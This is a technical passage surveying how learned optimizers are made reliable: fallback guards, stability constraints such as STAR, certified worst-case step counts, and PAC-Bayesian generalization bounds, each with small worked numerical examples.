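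Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, therefore designed a more tolerant guard for convex problems. It calculates how far a known fallback rule would move from the proposed point. The fallback stays still only at a solution, so a small distance suggests that the point is near one. In the one-parameter example, the fallback can be a gradient step of size 0.05, which covers half the distance to the minimum. It would move by 0.35 from θ = 0.7 and by 0.75 from θ = −1.5. The guard compares these distances with a reference value, which starts at the distance the fallback would move from θ = 1, or 0.5. With a safety factor of 0.99 the limit is 0.495, so the guard again keeps the move of −0.3 and rejects the move of −2.5.

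The reference value falls only when the run has made enough progress, so the parameters can sometimes get worse for a step or two. Heaton and colleagues proved that the parameters approach the set of solutions whatever the network proposes. The proof requires a convex problem, exact gradients and a fallback that converges on its own.

Their guard adds little computation on such problems. It needs the gradient at the proposed point, but the optimizer would compute that gradient next anyway if the move is accepted, so only rejected moves waste a gradient. In one experiment, Heaton and colleagues trained an optimizer to recover sparse signals and then tested it on signals with about twice as many nonzero entries. The optimizer diverged without the guard but converged with it, and the guard intervened only at steps 2, 7 and 12.

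Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022) adapted the idea to neural networks in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*. Their guard compares the learned optimizer with plain gradient descent and uses whichever gives the lower loss. It would reject the move of −0.3, because that move's loss of 2.45 is higher than gradient descent's 1.25. When training on random batches, they ran both optimizers for ten steps from the same starting point, then compared their losses on ten new batches. Comparing them after a single step would have failed, because the learned optimizer usually raised the loss considerably in its first few steps.

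The guard was tested on a copy of the 2016 LSTM optimizer that had been trained on a small MNIST classifier. On that task, the optimizer started to diverge after about 1,000 steps without the guard, but with it kept its fast start and went on improving. On convolutional networks, the learned optimizer diverged almost at once, while the guarded version performed about as well as gradient descent. On a dataset of interlocking spirals, the guarded version did better after 50,000 steps than either optimizer alone.

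Vítků and colleagues proved convergence for smooth, strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least some amount μ in every direction. Any update the guard accepts gives a loss at least as low as a gradient step would, so the descent inequality still applies. Their printed proof mistakenly replaces ‖∇f‖² by E/(2μ), where E is the gap between the current loss and the minimum, whereas strong convexity gives ‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μE. With this correction, each step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − 2μα(1 − αL/2), which is 0.25 in the example. The theorem still holds, and with exact gradients it holds for any step size below 2/L without the extra condition in the paper.

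The guarantee is weaker on real networks. The guard estimates the loss from ten batches, so it can pick the worse candidate when the two are nearly equal. On one simple dataset, the guarded optimizer began to diverge after about 20,000 steps, and using more batches fixed this. The method also computes two gradients per step, though it can do so in parallel, and comparing the candidates requires more loss evaluations.

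The choice of fallback also involves a trade-off. Adam beat the guarded optimizer in the long run on many of the tests because the fallback was plain gradient descent. Using Adam as the fallback improved the results on the spirals considerably, but the guard's guarantee depends on the fallback having one, and Adam doesn't.

An option that takes less computation is to stop using the learned rule for the rest of the run after its first bad step. *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* does this, so the guard adds at most one extra update per run. The user then loses any benefit that later learned steps might have brought.

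### Designing the optimizer to be stable

A designer can restrict a network's output instead of checking it. One early method, which Michael Moeller and colleagues published in 2019, allowed only moves that point downhill. They described a medical imaging case in which a purely learned method failed to reconstruct crucial details. The length of each move has to be limited too, since the move of −2.5 in the example also points downhill.

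Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, worked out such limits for a simplified case. The loss is quadratic with Hessian H, and the optimizer changes θ by −(αI + P)∇f. Here αI is ordinary gradient descent, which the designer fixes, and P is a learned matrix. Near the minimum, each step multiplies the distance from it by

A = I − (αI + P)H

Training is stable if no eigenvalue of A is larger than 1 in magnitude. Harrison and colleagues' theorem guarantees this if every eigenvalue of P lies between −α and 2/λ − α, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H. For f = 5θ² with α = 0.05, P can range from −0.05 to 0.15. Without the fixed term, the range would be 0 to 0.2. The fixed term therefore lets the learned part step slightly uphill without causing divergence, but leaves it less room for large downhill steps.

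As printed, the theorem covers any diagonalizable P with real eigenvalues, which is too broad. Let α = 0, let P have rows (0.1, 100) and (0, 0.2), and let H have rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). P's eigenvalues, 0.1 and 0.2, are well within the limits, but A has an eigenvalue of about −49. The theorem does hold if P is symmetric, as it always is for a coordinatewise rule, because then P is diagonal.

Harrison and colleagues used the analysis to redesign a 197-weight optimizer that Metz, Freeman and colleagues had published in 2022. The new version, STAR, has four changes:

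- It adds an update based on Adam and aggregated momentum, and the network sets the size of that update.
- Meta-training penalizes large weights in the network, which keeps the learned part small.
- The optimizer divides the network's output by a running average of the gradient's size.
- All its stored values are running averages, which can't grow without limit by themselves.

STAR, a modified version of an earlier learned optimizer, was meta-trained on one small image classifier for runs of 2,000 steps. It remained stable on runs almost 100 times as long, where the original optimizer diverged. The original also diverged on four new tasks, including training a transformer with 175 times as many parameters as the classifier. STAR kept reducing the loss on all four, and it roughly matched a tuned Adam when its meta-training used the right weight penalty.

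STAR adds little overhead to the original optimizer, since it reuses averages the optimizer already stores. The theorem covers only a fixed linear rule on a quadratic loss, so STAR has no proven guarantee for any neural network. The theorem gives a reason to expect the changes to help, but the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Constituting Mathematical Structures for Learning to Optimize*, approached the question from the other direction. They assumed that a rule converges on every smooth convex loss and that its moves vanish at a solution as the run goes on. They proved that every move must then have the form

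change in θ = −P∇f − b

where the matrix P stays bounded and the offset b goes to zero. Gradient descent, Newton's method and Nesterov's version of momentum all fit this form. It is necessary for convergence but does not guarantee it, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. With P = 1 and b = 0, the rule has the required form, but on f = 5θ² it multiplies θ by −9 at every step.

In one learned optimizer, an LSTM chooses only a step size for each parameter and an amount of momentum, and a fixed formula computes the update from them. Another term in the formula, b, is set to zero because a learned b became small but was not guaranteed to reach exactly zero. The optimizer was trained on random problems and tested on problems made from photographs. The 2016 LSTM optimizer and RNNprop struggled to get within 1% of the best loss, whereas the new optimizer reached it to the limit of the computer's precision.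 On a logistic-regression problem with real data, it converged more than ten times as fast as FISTA, a classical method.

These tests show that the restriction helps on new data, and here it didn't slow the optimizer. But the paper's summary table gives the method a tick for theory, which seems too generous because the method's form also permits divergence. The results also concern convex problems, and Liu and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

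Restricting the learned parts further can guarantee convergence. *A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms* (Ochs and Sucker, 2024) summarizes recent work of this kind. *Learning to optimize with guarantees* (2025) describes every algorithm that converges at a linear rate on certain classes of problems, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. A designer can then train the free parts without losing that rate. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026), which reviews the field as of November 2026, reports that such methods keep the convergence of established algorithms by limiting what the network may predict. So far these guarantees cover structured problems, not the training of large neural networks.

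### Certifying a fixed number of steps

*Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) computes a worst case for the number of steps the user will actually run. A guarantee of eventual convergence doesn't show how good the result will be after, say, 20 steps. Given a list of learned step sizes, a computer searches a class of convex functions for the one on which they perform worst. This search is a convex problem, called performance estimation, which standard software can solve.

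The worst case is easy to find by hand for parabolas. On a parabola with curvature c, two gradient steps of sizes α₁ and α₂ multiply the distance from the minimum by (1 − α₁c)(1 − α₂c). Suppose the practice tasks have curvatures of only 1 and 10, but new tasks can have any curvature in between.

| Step sizes | Distance left on the practice tasks | Worst case for any curvature from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
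| 0.1, then 1 | 0 | 2.03 times the start |
| 0.182 twice | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.115, then 0.431 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Meta-training would choose step sizes of 0.1 and 1, which solve both practice tasks exactly. On a task with a curvature of 5.5, these steps double the distance to the minimum. The pair with the best worst-case guarantee is 0.115 and 0.431, which cuts the distance at least roughly in half on every task in the range. The second step is more than twice the classical limit of 0.2, so a guarantee doesn't require small steps.

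The 2025 method adds worst-case performance to the training objective, so the designer chooses how much speed on typical problems to give up for a better guarantee. The guarantee applies only to a specified class of functions, and no one knows of a useful class that contains the losses of large neural networks.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Even without a bound on an optimizer's worst case, a user can estimate how often it fails. Suppose a finished optimizer fails on 20 of 1,000 new tasks, drawn at random from the kind the user cares about. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound of 5.9% on its true failure rate for such tasks, with 95% confidence. With two failures in 100 tasks, the bound would be about 14%.

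This calculation doesn't work if the designer used the same tasks to choose φ, since the optimizer's score on them would be too flattering. PAC-Bayesian bounds correct for this (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The designer starts with a probability distribution over possible optimizers that doesn't depend on the tasks, called the prior, and uses the tasks to shift it towards better ones. The bound has the following form:

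average loss on new tasks ≤ average loss on the practice tasks + a correction

The guarantee holds with high probability over the choice of practice tasks. The correction shrinks as the number of tasks grows and is larger the further the distribution has moved from the prior.

Sucker and Ochs (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms*, applied PAC-Bayesian theory to learned optimizers, starting with the step size and strength of momentum. A user can specify how likely convergence has to be, and can accept a lower probability to gain speed.

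Sucker, Fadili and Ochs (2024), in *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, extended the method to small neural networks that compute the updates. In one of their four experiments, the learned optimizer trained a small network to fit a curve, using all the data at every step. It reached the loss of the true curve in about 25 steps, while Adam, with a step size picked from 100 candidates, didn't reach it in 200. But the bound only guaranteed that the learned optimizer would do roughly as well as Adam on average. On quadratic problems with 200 unknowns, the bound did guarantee an advantage over a classical momentum rule. Even there, a few runs were unstable, and the average loss was far from the typical one.

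The certificate is computed during meta-training, which takes a lot of computation, and doesn't slow the optimizer afterwards. Sucker and colleagues name several limits. The bound covers only the loss after a fixed number of steps and doesn't guarantee that the run converges. It applies only to deterministic algorithms, which excludes ordinary training on random batches. It also describes the average over a distribution of optimizers, whereas their plots show the single most probable one.

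Later work has removed some of these limits. *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize* (2024) identifies properties of a training run that imply convergence, then bounds how often they will hold on new problems. The resulting guarantee is about the probability of convergence rather than the loss at one step. Bounds can also become uninformative when the optimizer gets very close to the solution, which *Deep FlexQP* (2025) addresses by measuring the error on a logarithmic scale. It still describes formal guarantees for learned optimizers as an open challenge.

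*Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) derives statistical guarantees for both hand-designed and learned optimizers. Statistical evidence can therefore support trust in either kind, and Adam's long track record is an informal example of such evidence.

All these bounds assume that the new tasks come from the same source as the practice tasks. In the table above, an optimizer that uses steps of 0.1 and 1 would get a perfect score on any number of tasks with curvatures of 1 and 10. A bound based on that score would be correct for such tasks but useless for a curvature of 5.5. Similarly, a bound for the 2016 LSTM optimizer on sigmoid networks would have held, but its user would still have been surprised by its behavior on ReLU networks. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* notes that the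 assumption is often unrealistic or hard to verify. It is reasonable for someone who solves the same kind of problem every day, but nobody can specify all the tasks that people will use a general-purpose optimizer like VeLO on.

### Low loss and the model it produces

Every guarantee above concerns the loss, or the distance to a point where the loss is low. Neural networks usually have many such points, and the optimizer affects which one a training run reaches.

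Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and has one training example, input (1, 1) with answer 2. Any θ with θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 has zero loss. From (0, 0), gradient descent reaches (1, 1), because the two gradients are always equal. A rule that changes only θ₁ reaches (2, 0). On the new input (1, −1), the first model predicts 0 and the second predicts 2. A convergence proof would cover both rules equally, and a guard that compares training losses would not favor either.

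Harrison and colleagues optimized only training loss, to keep the comparisons simple. They note that meta-training can use held-out loss instead, and suggest biasing the optimizer towards solutions that generalize well. Held-out loss would distinguish the two models above if the held-out examples included inputs like (1, −1). It would not reveal differences on inputs that nobody thought to include, so people who rely on the trained model still have to test it, whichever optimizer produced it.
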